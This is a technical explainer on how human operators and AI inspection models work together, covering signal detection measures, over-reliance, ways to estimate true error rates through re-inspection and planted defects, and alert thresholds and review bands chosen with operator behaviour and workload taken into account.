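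In a chess experiment, the AI's advice fell from 80% correct to 20% correct after 20 of 30 moves. The share of good moves people made after seeing the advice dropped from 70% to 21% over the next five moves, then recovered to 33% over the last five. The moves they chose before seeing the advice showed no comparable drop, so they could still play as well on their own but had not yet learned to stop following the AI. An inspection model that suddenly deteriorates could cause similar errors before operators adjust, and operators who get no feedback on their decisions could take much longer to notice.

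### d′ and the criterion for the pair

An operator and AI working together can find more defects simply by rejecting more parts. Signal detection theory separates the pair's ability to tell defective parts from sound ones (d′) from its readiness to reject (the decision criterion, c). Both come from the final decisions:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here H is the share of defective parts that the pair rejects, and F is the share of sound parts it rejects. The function z is the inverse of Φ, so z(0.95) is 1.645. A criterion c of 0 lies midway between the centres of the two humps. Positive values mean the pair is reluctant to reject, and negative values mean it rejects readily. The earlier threshold t is the same cutoff measured from the centre of the sound hump, so t = c + d′/2.

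Suppose an operator working alone rejects 90% of defective parts and 10% of sound ones. The operator then reviews only the parts that the AI flags at the loose threshold, which include 95% of defective parts and 5% of sound ones. If the operator's rejection rates stay the same on flagged parts, the operator and AI together reject 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5% of defective parts and 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5% of sound ones.

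| | Defective parts rejected | Sound parts rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator alone | 90% | 10% | 2.56 | 0 |
| AI alone | 95% | 5% | 3.29 | 0 |
| Operator and AI, flagged-only review | 85.5% | 0.5% | 3.63 | 0.76 |
| Best combination, at the same F | 94% | 0.5% | 4.17 | 0.49 |

The pair has a higher d′ than either the operator or the AI alone, but it lets through about 7 of the 50 defects, compared with 5 for the operator alone and 2 or 3 for the AI alone. Because d′ doesn't show this difference, a plant should also report c. The calculation also overstates the pair's performance, because sound parts that trigger alerts tend to look defective, and a real operator would probably reject more than 10% of them.

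The pair's criterion implies how much worse an escape is than rejecting a sound part. For normal curves of equal width, β = exp(c × d′), which here is 15.8. With 199 sound parts for every defective one, this β is optimal if an escape costs 199/15.8, or about 13, times as much as rejecting a sound part. If an escape costs the plant far more than that, the pair is too reluctant to reject. This is only a rough check, because the pair's real score distributions won't quite match two normal curves.

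The best possible combination has

d′best = √(d′operator² + d′AI²)

To reach it, the operator would need to see the AI's score instead of just an alert, and combine that score with their own impression, giving more weight to whichever is more accurate. The operator's errors would also have to be independent of the AI's.

People fall well short of this benchmark. Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, asked 113 people in three experiments whether random patterns contained more blue or more orange. An automated aid was right 93% of the time (d′ = 3). In the first experiment, participants were right about 84% of the time alone and 90% with the aid, so they would have done better by copying it every time. Their average rates imply a d′ of about 2.0 alone and 2.6 with the aid, while the best combination of their judgments and the aid's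 would have reached 3.6. The aid in this experiment also showed the strength of its evidence, but participants gained no more from it than those in the second experiment, who saw only its verdict.

Bartlett and McCarley compared the results with seven models of how people might combine their judgement with the aid's. The closest match for d′ was probability matching, which here means deferring to the aid on a random 93% of items. But participants' criteria didn't fit that model, so they may have used another strategy that was about as inefficient.

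Calculating the criterion c separately for items with and without an alert shows how strongly the AI's output influences the operator. Participants in the first experiment shifted their criterion by 1.26 between the aid's two answers. Making the best use of the aid's yes-or-no answers would have required a shift of about 2.7, so participants followed the aid only about half as much as they should have.

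*Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task* (2024) found similar inefficiency, as did *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task*, whose task is closer to industrial inspection. Both studies used laboratory tasks, and an experienced inspector may do better with a familiar system.

An overall d′ can also hide the harm done by individual AI errors. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, participants' d′ was highest when the aid was correct, lower when there was no aid, and lowest when the aid was wrong.

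Shared errors reduce what any combination can achieve. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, give the chance that both are wrong on the same item as

P(both wrong) = e₁e₂ + ρ √(e₁(1 − e₁) e₂(1 − e₂))

where e₁ and e₂ are the two error rates and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If the operator is wrong on 15% of items and the AI on 5%, independent errors coincide on 0.75% of items. With a correlation of 0.4, they coincide on 3.9%, which leaves the operator's own judgement able to correct only about a fifth of the AI's mistakes. Errors are likely to be correlated if the model learned from operators' past verdicts.

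The formulas for d′ and c also apply to catching the AI's errors, with H as the share of wrong outputs that the operator overrules and F as the share of correct outputs that the operator overrules. A rate of 0 or 1 makes z infinite, so Peh and colleagues add half an error to the number caught and one to the total, turning 50 out of 50 into 50.5 out of 51. With the same correction to F, operator A has a d′ of about 4.4 and operator B about −0.9. The negative value means that B overrules correct outputs more often than wrong ones.

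### Do these measures capture trust or behaviour?

Many researchers want to know whether people's trust in an AI is calibrated, meaning that it matches how trustworthy the AI is. Appropriate reliance instead means following the AI when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Benk and Sokol (October 2026) object that researchers measure calibrated trust and appropriate reliance in largely the same way, for example by counting how often people agree with the AI.

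The objection is sound where agreement is the only measure, because an operator can know how often an AI is wrong without knowing which outputs are wrong. Operators A and B might both say, correctly, that the AI is right 95% of the time, so their trust is perfectly calibrated. They might also agree with it equally often, even though A catches every error and B accepts every error but rejects more correct outputs.

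Not all research makes this mistake. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 13 measured over-reliance separately and 10 used relative AI reliance. But the review excluded studies that measured only agreement, switching or accuracy, so it can't show how common the mistake is. Some researchers use a questionnaire instead of observing behaviour. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), a study of decision support in industrial tasks, makes this clear by reporting "intended reliance", which is participants' stated willingness to use a system for later decisions.

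People's attitudes towards an AI only partly predict how they behave when using it. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who scored higher on a questionnaire about trust and reliance followed the AI's advice more often, but the scores accounted for only 18% of the variation. Liu's reanalysis suggests a similar gap between self-assessment and behaviour. A tutorial made people who had misjudged their own performance more realistic about it, but participants who took the tutorial did no better when the AI misled them.

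A plant can measure trust calibration separately by asking operators what share of alerts they think are true and subtracting the actual validity. An operator who answers 30% when validity is 9% trusts the alerts too much, regardless of how they respond to them. The plant can ask the same question about misses and about each type of defect.

Reliance has two parts, how often an operator follows the AI and how well they choose when to follow it. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates the losses from each by comparing people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. If the evidence always revealed the AI's errors, that ideal operator would follow 95% of the AI's outputs and be right every time. Following only 93% lowers accuracy by at least 2 points, which is all that operator A loses. Operator B loses 12 points,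 2 from overruling the AI too often and 10 from overruling it in the wrong cases.

Benk and Sokol reply that this kind of analysis works only when the options, the costs and the meaning of a correct answer are already settled. Most inspection comes close to meeting these conditions, since a solder joint either holds or doesn't and a plant can estimate what each error costs. But when nobody can establish the cause of an ultrasonic signal, there is no known right answer. The plant can still calculate how often and how quickly operators respond and agree, but not whether they were right to defer.

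## Finding the true error rates

Most plants know how many alerts their operators confirmed, but not how many defects there were. An operator who dismisses a real defect records it as a false alert, and a defect that the AI misses may never enter the record. To measure these errors, a plant needs evidence beyond its operators' routine verdicts.

### What the routine record hides

Suppose an operator reviews only the flagged parts in the 10,000-part example, at the loose threshold. The AI has flagged about 48 of the 50 defects, along with 498 sound parts. The operator confirms 80% of the true alerts and 2% of the false ones, so the record lists 48 defects. That total is close to the actual 50, but 10 of the listed parts are sound, and 12 real defects have passed inspection. Anyone who assumes the operator's verdicts are correct will conclude that the AI found every defect and the operator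 made no mistakes.

A second check may correct only one kind of error. In *Detecting Manufacturing Defects in PCBs via Data-Centric Machine Learning*, the second operator examined only the pins labelled "Bad" under the microscope. This catches sound pins mislabelled "Bad", but a defective pin that the first operator labelled "Good" stays in the data as a false call.

Such errors can go unnoticed for years. Sanquist, Morrow and colleagues (2022), in *Human Factors in Nondestructive Examination*, describe crack signals that inspectors found in a weld at the Duane Arnold nuclear plant in 2007. A review showed that the signals had been present in the 1999 and 2005 inspections. At the North Anna plant, inspectors missed five large flaws in a weld, which were discovered only when the weld leaked during machining.

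### How wrong verdicts spread

Pfab and Rothering trained their circuit-board filter on operators' verdicts and tested it against the same verdicts. If an operator had dismissed a real defect, the test counted removing it as correct. Suppose the operators had dismissed one in five of the real defects they saw. The data would then contain about 1,156 real defects labelled as false calls, in addition to the 4,622 confirmed defects. A filter that just met both targets would remove 1% of the confirmed defects (46) and 40% of the false calls. If it removed the mislabelled defects at the same 40% rate, it would remove 462 of them, and its true slip rate would be almost 9% instead of the measured 1%.

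Retraining can make the problem worse. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) analyses systems that retrain on a growing set of examples, some labelled by people and some by the current model. Retraining made classifiers more accurate but also more biased. A plant would create a similar loop if it added every unflagged part to the training data, labelled as sound. At the loose threshold, the AI would supply about 9,450 of every 10,000 labels. If the AI missed a certain kind of defect, each round of retraining would teach it again that parts with that defect were sound.

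Wrong verdicts can also make a stricter threshold look better than it is. Moving from the loose to the strict threshold removes 398 false alerts and about six true ones. Those six defects have low scores, and operators may well find them hard to see too. If operators dismiss five of the six, the plant will record only one real defect among about 404 alerts. The loose threshold then seems worthwhile only if a miss costs about 400 times as much as a false alert. The correct figure is 68. Alerts that operators dismiss prevent few escapes, but the plant might do better to help operators recognise faint defects than to stop flagging them.

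### Re-inspecting a sample of alerts

To check the operators' verdicts, a plant can mix random samples of confirmed and dismissed alerts and give them to an experienced inspector. The inspector should see neither the first verdict nor the AI's marks, because people tend to accept an earlier explanation, as they did at Palisades. In EPRI's US field trial, EPRI analysts used the AI while the plant's contractor inspected the same data in the usual way, and the two teams communicated only through the plant's staff.

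The sample of dismissed alerts should be the larger one, because few dismissed alerts are real defects. In the example above, the operator dismissed about 497 alerts, of which 9 or 10 were real. A sample of 300 would contain about six real defects and take five hours to inspect at one minute per part. The result would still be imprecise. Six defects in 300 parts give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.7% to 4.3%, which means the operator confirms somewhere between 64% and 91% of the real defects shown to them.

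The second inspector may also make the same mistakes as the first, especially if both had the same training. Re-inspection can do harm if it overturns correct rejections. *Automated Visual Inspection*, a guidance page for medicine manufacturers, warns that staff who recheck containers rejected by a machine may pass some with real defects. It adds that the US Food and Drug Administration could regard the practice as "testing-into-compliance". A manufacturer can avoid this by leaving the rejection in place and using the second verdict only to measure errors.

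### Re-inspecting unflagged items

A plant can find out what the AI misses in normal production only by checking unflagged items. It takes a random sample of them and has someone inspect the sample as carefully as possible. Often the inspector finds nothing, and the plant then needs to know how much that proves.

The earlier formula for the highest plausible miss rate, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), also works here if n is the number of items inspected without finding a defect. When n is large, it comes close to a simpler one:

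highest plausible defect rate ≈ 3/n

If a plant inspects n items and finds no defects, it can be 95% confident that the defect rate is at most about 3/n. The 3 is −ln(0.05), or 2.996, rounded up. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* explains this "rule of three" to surgeons and credits it to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley. To be 95% confident that the defect rate is at most 0.1%, the plant would have to inspect 3,000 items without finding a defect, which would take almost seven hours at eight seconds each.

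Even a limit of 0.1% is weak when defects are rare. It allows for about 9 defects among the 9,450 unflagged parts in the example. Since the AI flagged about 48 defective parts, the 3,000 sound parts show only that its detection rate is at least 83%. The true rate of missed defects is about 1 in 3,800 unflagged parts. To lower the limit to that rate, the plant would need to check about 11,400 unflagged parts in a row without finding a defect, and it would have only a 5% chance of doing so.

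The formula also assumes that the inspector never misses a defect. In the guide by Posset and colleagues, a particle counts as visible if inspectors can detect it at least 70% of the time. With a 70% detection rate, the limit rises to 3/(0.7n), so reaching a 0.1% limit requires checking about 4,300 items. The inspector may do even worse on unflagged items, because people miss a larger share of defects when defects are rare. *Pairing human and machine-vision in industrial inspection tasks* (1993) describes this as a general limit on re-inspection.

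Re-inspection works better when defects are common. *Automated visual inspection of CMS HGCAL silicon sensor surface* reports hand labels for all 5,030 images from 15 sensors, and about 9% of the images showed a scratch, dust or another anomaly. The model had missed 12 of these anomalous images, or 2.5%. Ten showed light scratches or small dust particles, and two showed new kinds of anomaly. Checking only a random 10% of the images the model passed would have left a 28% chance of finding none of the 12. Small samples therefore need to be pooled over many sensors to give a useful estimate of the miss rate.

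Medicine manufacturers use both approaches. Posset and colleagues suggest validating the machine by having people re-inspect a batch it has inspected, or part of one (5,000 units, for example). Between validations, the manufacturer can track the results of the samples that people inspect from every batch.

### Laboratory tests and customer returns

Some defects are invisible to any inspector. For medicines in containers or solutions that people can't see through clearly, Posset and colleagues recommend destructive tests on a random sample. A laboratory filters the liquid through a membrane and searches the membrane for particles under a microscope. The test must take place in very clean air, or the laboratory may find particles it introduced itself. An electronics plant could similarly cut through a solder joint and examine the cross-section.

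These tests can settle cases on which inspectors disagree, but they destroy the product and take time. Random samples are usually small, so even when a sample contains no errors, the rule of three gives a high upper limit on the error rate. A plant can learn more from each test by choosing suspicious items, but it can't then use the results to estimate the error rate for all items.

If the plant has stored the image, the AI's score and the operator's verdict for each serial number, an engineer can check at little cost whether the AI missed the defect in a returned part or the operator dismissed it. Posset and colleagues advise isolating and identifying particles found in returned medicines, which helps to show where they came from. However, returns arrive late and cover only the defects that customers notice and report, so a low number of returns is poor evidence that few defects escape.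 Some parts also fail because of damage after the inspection rather than a defect that inspection missed.

### Why planted defects need fewer items

With planted defects, the plant knows the right answer in advance and doesn't have to wait for rare defects to occur. ASNT's *NASA Explores Data-Driven Approach to Risk-Informed NDE for Spaceflight Hardware* reports that 33,630 inspections of bolt holes over three years produced six crack-like indications. At that rate, it would take more than 14 years to collect 29, and nobody would know how many cracks the inspectors had missed.

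A test with 29 planted cracks can take less than a day. By the formula for the highest plausible miss rate, finding all 29 supports a detection rate of at least 90% with 95% confidence. Finding all the cracks in a test with 59 supports a rate of at least 95% with the same confidence. This calculation doesn't depend on prevalence. At a prevalence of 0.5%, a plant would have to examine about 5,800 ordinary parts to come across 29 defects, and it would need a near-perfect method to identify them all.

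The aerospace industry uses the 29-crack test to qualify inspectors. According to ASTM's *Data Points*, an inspector who misses one crack may be tested on 17 more, and finding 45 of the 46 also supports a 90% detection rate with 95% confidence. That is correct for a fixed test of 46 cracks. But the two-stage test gives an inspector two chances to pass. One whose true detection rate is exactly 90% has about a 7% chance of passing overall, so the test is slightly easier than 95% confidence implies.

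Many good inspectors also fail the test. Someone who detects 95% of cracks has only a 23% probability of finding all 29, or a 37% probability of passing with the second chance. A failed test therefore doesn't prove that the detection rate is below 90%. NASA guidance describes a method that needs fewer than 29 flawed specimens when the inspection uses a signal threshold.

All these figures assume that the planted defects are independent and of the same type and size. Finding 29 large cracks proves nothing about small ones, and may not prove much about large cracks in a part with a different shape. The weld at North Anna had a taper that the standard test specimens lacked, and the site's own tests did not prevent flaws from being missed. Planted defects also can't reveal kinds of defect that nobody thought to include, so a plant still needs to re-inspect some unflagged items.

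The stage at which a plant inserts test defects determines what the test measures. Suppose the plant inserts 59 defects before the AI inspects the data, the AI flags 56, and the operator confirms 50 of those. The AI has found 95% of the defects, the operator has confirmed 89% of those flagged, and the two together have caught 85%. To test whether an operator catches the AI's misses, the plant has to add defects without alerts to the data the operator reviews. It should also mix in sound items, since an operator who rejects everything will find every inserted defect.

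### Fictional threats in airport baggage

Airports have used planted defects on a large scale for decades. Their X-ray machines occasionally add the image of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a passenger's bag, a technique called threat image projection. Airports typically do this with 1% to 4% of bags, according to *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025). A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the system shows whether it was an added image. If it was, the screener checks the bag again without it. The system also tells screeners when they have missed an added image, according to *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005).

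Buser and colleagues analysed 1.2 million fictional threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They wanted to know how many threats it takes to tell good screeners from weaker ones. To judge this, they measured the reliability of the scores, which is the share of the variation that comes from real differences between people. On average, reaching a reliability of 0.7 took 125 threats per screener, and reaching 0.8 took 214. They recommend at least 0.8 if the score has consequences for the individual, such as compulsory training. A factory that planted one defect per shift would need most of a year to judge an operator by that standard, though it could judge the whole team much sooner.

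Screeners with better scores on fictional threats were also more likely to find real prohibited items. In 1,184 covert tests, people tried to carry such items through the checkpoint, and screeners found 79% of them. Screeners detected a larger share of the fictional threats, so an airport can use the scores to compare people or periods, but it shouldn't read a score of 90% as the detection rate for real threats.

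### Known bad parts and virtual flaws

Medicine manufacturers run kits of known defective containers through their inspection machines before and after each batch. According to *Q&As on Automated Visual Inspection (AVI)*, this check mainly shows that the cameras, lights and software settings work. A kit of obvious defects may not reveal that the machine has become worse at finding faint ones.

Manufacturers use a more demanding kit to qualify machines and people. Posset and colleagues recommend that 10% to 20% of the containers in the kit be defective and that staff mark these invisibly. A new inspector must find all the critical defects and stay below a limit for false rejects, such as 5% to 10%. The machine inspects the kit at least ten times. This shows how consistent the machine is, but ten passes over the same 29 defects are not the same as one pass over 290 different ones.

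Ultrasonic inspectors can make fewer physical samples by using virtual flaws. Software extracts the signal of a real crack from a recording and inserts it elsewhere in clean data. EPRI used virtual flaws to train its model for reactor lids because the available recordings contained only cracks that ran along the tube and none that ran around it.

EPRI also tested the model on more than five times as much data as a standard qualification requires. The model flagged every flawed region, but it also flagged 13% to 59% of the data, compared with 2% in the field trial. The specimens were full of flaws, so they were useful for testing detection but not for predicting the number of alerts in a plant.

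### Does feedback from planted defects help?

Operators seldom learn which defects they missed, but when the defects are planted, they can find out at once. Virkkunen, Haapalainen and colleagues (2017), in *Effect of Feedback and Variation on Inspection Reliability*, tested whether such feedback helps ultrasonic inspectors. They extracted the signals of three cracks in a steel weld and varied the signals' strength and position to create new images. Nine inspectors on a week-long course searched sets of 150 images, many of which had no flaw. About half saw their hits, misses and false calls after each practice image, while the others practised without feedback.

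The researchers measured the crack size that each inspector could find at least 90% of the time, with 95% confidence. By the end of the course, three of the four inspectors who got feedback had clearly improved. The fourth got better at finding small cracks but still missed some large ones, so that inspector's measured crack size didn't improve.

The study is too small to settle the question. The researchers excluded one inspector who had made 1,290 false calls, which left four in each group. The inspectors who received feedback completed three or four full tests, compared with one or two in the other group, so extra practice may explain part of their improvement. Because there were only three original cracks, these inspectors may also have learned to recognise those signals rather than cracks in general.

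Evidence from a real production line supports this. *An Industrial Study of the Effects of Feedback and Fault Density* (1973) followed inspectors of glass items for ten months. After twelve weeks, they began to receive faster feedback on their performance, and the share of faults they missed fell by half. The paper attributes this to better detection, not just a greater readiness to reject. But the study compares the same group before and after the change, so something else may have contributed.

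### Three objections to planting defects

Operators may learn to recognise the planted items. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, tested this with 83 professional screeners and 600 images from an airport. In about one image in six, the planted threat lay at an odd angle to the objects around it, which made it easier to find. Without this flaw, the screeners would have missed 12.8% of threats, only slightly more than the 11.7% they did miss. Projecting threats into nearly empty trays and other simple images distorted the results more. When the researchers left these images out, the detection rate was about 10 percentage points lower.

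Familiarity with the test images can also raise scores. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, detection of fictional threats improved over the four years, but the researchers couldn't tell how much of this came from skill rather than from seeing the same images again. They advise replacing the easiest images once the average detection rate approaches 90%. The *Q&As* warn of a similar problem with AI, since a neural network can learn the traces left by making an artificial defect instead of the defect itself. A plant should therefore test its model on defects that weren't used to train it, preferably ones made in a different way.

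The second objection is that planted defects change what operators expect. People find more defects when defects are common, so a week of intensive testing will probably overstate their usual performance. On the Siemens line, adding 29 planted defects to one day's alerts would raise the share of real defects from 1.1% to 1.9%, while adding one a day for 29 days would barely change it.

If a factory plants defects permanently, operators' higher expectation of finding defects becomes a benefit. Hopkin, in *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, reports an experiment in which screeners detected threats better during a set with many of them, and continued to do better when threats became rare again. But operators may come to treat the test as the only source of defects. Buser and colleagues warn that a screener may assume a bag is safe once the system indicates it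 contains no fictional threat. Airports can counter this with covert tests that use real objects. A factory should also leave planted defects out of its production statistics, or they will inflate alert validity.

Finally, a planted part may reach a customer. The *Q&As* cite this risk of a mix-up as a reason not to interrupt a batch for routine tests, and advise testing during a batch only after a repair, restart or suspected fault. Posset and colleagues recommend a logbook for each kit. A plant can also count the test parts in and out, and have a scanner at the packing station stop any part whose serial number belongs to a kit.

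Virtual defects avoid the physical risk, but the software must show the operator the original image afterwards. Otherwise, a real defect in the same part could escape because the operator thinks the whole image was a test.

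## Choosing thresholds with the operator's behaviour counted in

A plant that chooses its alert threshold from the AI's error rates alone assumes that operators respond to alerts the same way at every threshold. If operators confirm fewer real defects when most alerts are false, the plant can catch more defects in total with a stricter threshold, even though the AI misses more of them. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, made this argument for automated factories, cockpits and power-plant control rooms. They modelled the automated monitor and its operator as two detectors working from partly overlapping evidence. They found that designers usually chose the best threshold for the monitor alone, which was not the best for the two together.

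### Joint detection in the 10,000-part example

In flagged-only review, the operator and AI catch a defect only if the AI flags it and the operator then confirms it:

joint detection rate = D × h

D is the AI's detection rate and h is the share of true alerts that the operator confirms. Planners of security systems use the same product for sensors and the people who assess their alarms, according to Bandlow, Jones and colleagues (2016), in *The Impact of False and Nuisance Alarms on the Design Optimization*. But the planners usually assume that those people are always ready and never ignore an alarm. If h depends on alert validity V, and V depends on the threshold t, the formula becomes:

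joint detection rate = D(t) × h(V(t))

The table applies it to the 10,000 parts, of which 50 are defective. The confirmation rates are invented.

| False-alert rate | Alerts | Alert validity | True alerts | Share of true alerts confirmed (invented) | Defects caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 1,243 | 4% | 49 | 50% | 25 |
| 5% (loose threshold) | 545 | 9% | 48 | 70% | 33 |
| 2% | 244 | 18% | 45 | 82% | 37 |
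| 1% (strict threshold) | 141 | 29% | 42 | 90% | 37 |
| 0.37% | 73 | 50% | 36 | 95% | 35 |

At the loosest setting, the AI flags 98% of the defects, but half of them still escape. The strict threshold catches about four more defects than the loose one and needs a quarter as many checks.

The loose threshold leads to more defects being caught if the operator confirms more than about 79% of its true alerts, since 79% of 47.5 is 37.5, the number caught under the strict threshold. More generally, tightening the threshold increases the number of defects caught when the operator's confirmation rate rises by a larger factor than the AI's detection rate falls. Here the AI's rate falls from 95% to 83%, so the operator's has to rise by at least 14%, for example from 70% to 80%.

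The operator's behaviour also changes how much a miss must cost to justify the loose threshold. With a perfectly consistent operator, the loose threshold was worth its extra false alerts once a miss cost about 68 times as much as a false alert. With the invented rates, it produces more false alerts and more escapes than the strict threshold, so no cost ratio can justify it. If the operator confirmed 85% of true alerts at the loose threshold, that threshold would catch about three more defects than the strict one, and a miss would have to cost about 137 times as much as a false alert to justify using it.

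### When operators see every part

In full review with marks, the operator can also find defects that the AI did not flag:

joint detection rate = D × h + (1 − D) × u

Let u be the share of the AI's misses that the operator finds, and suppose it is 50% at both thresholds. The loose threshold leaves two or three defects unflagged, so the operator's search raises the total found from 33 to about 34. The strict threshold leaves about eight unflagged, and the search adds four, for a total of 42. The loose threshold now leads to more defects being found only if the operator confirms more than 85% of its true alerts.

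That advantage depends on operators continuing to search. If the strict threshold's better alerts lead them to ignore the unmarked parts, its total falls back to 37, and the loose threshold does better at a confirmation rate of 76%. Searching 10,000 parts at eight seconds each also takes 22 hours, so this arrangement suits a few large ultrasonic recordings better than a fast production line.

When the AI provides a second check, the operator has already removed most of the defects, so a larger share of the alerts on the remaining parts are false. If the operator found 45 of the 50 defects, about 1% of the alerts on passed parts would be true at the loose threshold and about 4% at the strict one, assuming the operator's and the AI's errors are independent. A plant that moves its AI from first check to second should therefore reconsider the threshold, even if the model stays the same.

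### Deciding the clear cases automatically

A plant can use two thresholds instead of one. It passes parts with very low scores, rejects those with very high scores, and sends the rest to a person. The "grey channel" in the inspection of injectable medicines works similarly.

Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, treat the choice of the two thresholds as an optimisation problem. The model gives each item a calibrated probability of being positive (defective, in inspection), so 20% of the items scored 0.2 are positive. Items below the lower threshold count as negative, those above the upper one count as positive, and people review the rest. A computer tries many pairs of thresholds and keeps the best pair that stays within a given review budget.

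A plant needs to choose carefully what to maximise. The formula in the paper counts only true positives, so a plant could maximise it by rejecting every part without review. Muric and Minton say that users can instead use the number of correct decisions or a measure based on costs. If all errors cost the same, the best items for people to review are those with probabilities closest to 50%.

Muric and Minton simulated 10,000 items with scores mostly near 0 or 1. They measured success with F1, which combines precision and the detection rate and has a maximum of 1. Reviewing 20% of the items gave an F1 of about 0.93, and each further increase in review helped less. On scores from their own record-matching system, F1 was above 0.985 with fewer than 3% of the items reviewed. But they had no true labels for those records and calculated F1 by assuming that the scores were calibrated, so a model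 that was confidently wrong would have received an equally high F1.

They also assumed that reviewers never make mistakes. With that assumption, costs determine the band directly:

pass automatically if p < r / C_M

reject automatically if p > 1 − r / C_S

where r is the cost of a review, C_M the cost of a missed defect and C_S the cost of scrapping a sound part. If these are $0.50, $100 and $5, people should review every part with a probability between 0.5% and 90%. The band is far from centred on 50%, because a missed defect costs so much more than a scrapped part.

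If the operator confirms only 70% of real defects, a defective part sent to review has a 30% chance of getting through. Automatic rejection then becomes cheaper than review at a defect probability of about 13% instead of 90%. In the 10,000-part example, the machine would reject about 74 parts, half of them defective. The operator would review the other 471 alerts and confirm 70% of the 11 real defects among them. The number of defects caught would rise from 33 to 44, but 37 sound parts would be scrapped. On these costs, the change would cost about $190 and prevent about $1,100 in escapes.

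The gain would be smaller if operators already confirm nearly all high-scoring defects and mainly miss faint ones. Automatic rejection also removes the most convincing alerts from the operator's queue. Only about 2% of the remaining alerts would be true, which could lower the confirmation rate to below 70%.

### Measuring which cases people should decide

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, measured people's performance instead of assuming it. They asked 1,501 people to each judge whether 30 statements were true or false. Participants saw an AI's calibrated probability that each statement was true and could look for evidence online. From the 45,030 judgements, the researchers estimated how often people were right at each probability.

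When the AI gave a probability of 50%, people were right 62% of the time, better than the 50% they would have got by following it. When it gave a probability below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better by accepting its answer. They also spent about 40% less time on statements the AI rated as certainly true than on those it rated at 50%.

The curve implied that the AI should decide the cases it was confident about and people should decide the rest. The researchers predicted the accuracy of five arrangements and then tested all five on a new group of participants.

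| Arrangement | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|
| AI decides confident cases; people decide the rest and see its probability | 75.1% |
| AI decides confident cases; people decide the rest without seeing its probability | 74.8% |
| People decide everything and see its exact probability | 73.5% |
| People decide everything and see one of three probability levels | 73.2% |
| People decide everything without AI | 67.3% |

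Every prediction came within 1.6 percentage points of the result. The best division of work gained less than two points over full automation, which would have given 73.3%. Most of that gain came from choosing which cases to give to people, and showing them the AI's probability on those cases added almost nothing.

An inspection line would need its own curve, because in the study about 65% of the statements were true, every error counted equally, and participants learned the right answer after each judgement. Where defects are rare and missed ones are costly, the band for human review could be very different. The method is still useful because it measures how reviewers behave instead of assuming it.

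*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why adding a person can make decisions worse. People may count the same evidence twice, by treating the AI's output as new evidence when it rests largely on what they have already seen. If they combined the evidence perfectly, they would always add something. The model predicts that the AI should decide alone as soon as it becomes more accurate than the person if their evidence overlaps severely, but only once it is more accurate by some margin if the overlap is moderate. The overlap is much greater when the operator and the AI look at the same photograph than when the operator can also turn the part over or put it under a microscope.

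### How many alerts people can check

A threshold that works on paper fails if operators cannot keep up with the alerts. Bandlow and colleagues studied this for a site guarded by alarm sensors. If an operator needs 45 seconds per alarm, 1,920 alarms fill a full 24 hours. Queues form well before that point because alarms arrive irregularly. For one operator, a standard approximation gives the average wait:

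average wait = s × ρ / (1 − ρ) × (1 + C²) / 2

Here s is the average time per check, ρ is the share of the operator's time spent on checks, and C is the standard deviation of the check time divided by its average. Suppose the 10,000 parts pass during an eight-hour shift, checks average 45 seconds, and C is 0.1. At the loose threshold, checks take up 85% of the operator's time, and an alert waits just over two minutes on average. At the strict threshold, they take up 22%, and the average wait is about six seconds. If a new lamp raised the number of alerts to 1,300, as in the earlier example, two operators could not clear them in one shift.

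In Bandlow and colleagues' model, making the sensors more sensitive eventually made the system worse for a team of one or two operators. The sensors detected more, but the operators assessed alarms too late for guards to stop the intruder. The model added a delay of 10 or 20 seconds at higher alarm rates to represent operators' distrust, which made the decline worse. The researchers had no data on real operators and chose those delays for illustration, so the model shows how a system can fail but doesn't establish how many alarms it would take.

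When there are more alerts than the operator can check, the order of checking strongly affects how many defects they see. Suppose there is time for only 200 checks per shift at the loose threshold. If the operator takes alerts as they arrive and the rest of the parts pass unchecked, they will see about 17 of the 50 defects. If the plant can hold the parts and present those with the highest scores first, they will see about 44. On a line that can't wait, raising the threshold until it produces about 200 alerts has nearly the same effect. A plant should still leave some spare checking capacity, since a bad batch or a lighting fault can multiply the alerts within minutes.

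### Models that learn when to ask a person

A score threshold sends people the cases that are difficult for the AI, but people don't always do better on those cases. An operator may immediately recognise glare that gets a middling score, yet do no better than chance on a faint crack with a similar score. Learning-to-defer methods try to tell such cases apart. As Muric and Minton describe them, a model jointly learns how to classify a case and when to hand it to a person. Some versions also choose among several people, so they could send weld signals to one inspector and surface marks to another.

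Training such a system requires examples with both a person's verdict and the true answer, and few plants have many such examples for rare defects. If the plant uses operators' verdicts as the truth, the system will be trained as if operators were always right. According to Agarwal and colleagues, these methods also generally don't account for how people's beliefs and effort change with the cases they receive. An operator who was 90% accurate on a mixed sample may do worse on a queue that contains only doubtful parts.

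Other researchers change the model to suit the person using it. *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (2020) describes training a classifier to maximise the value of the human-AI team's decisions instead of its own accuracy. The resulting models were sometimes less accurate where their confidence was low, since a person would decide those cases anyway, and more accurate where it was high. The method assumed that people fully trust a confident AI and stop thinking about the case, a habit that would be dangerous in an inspection.

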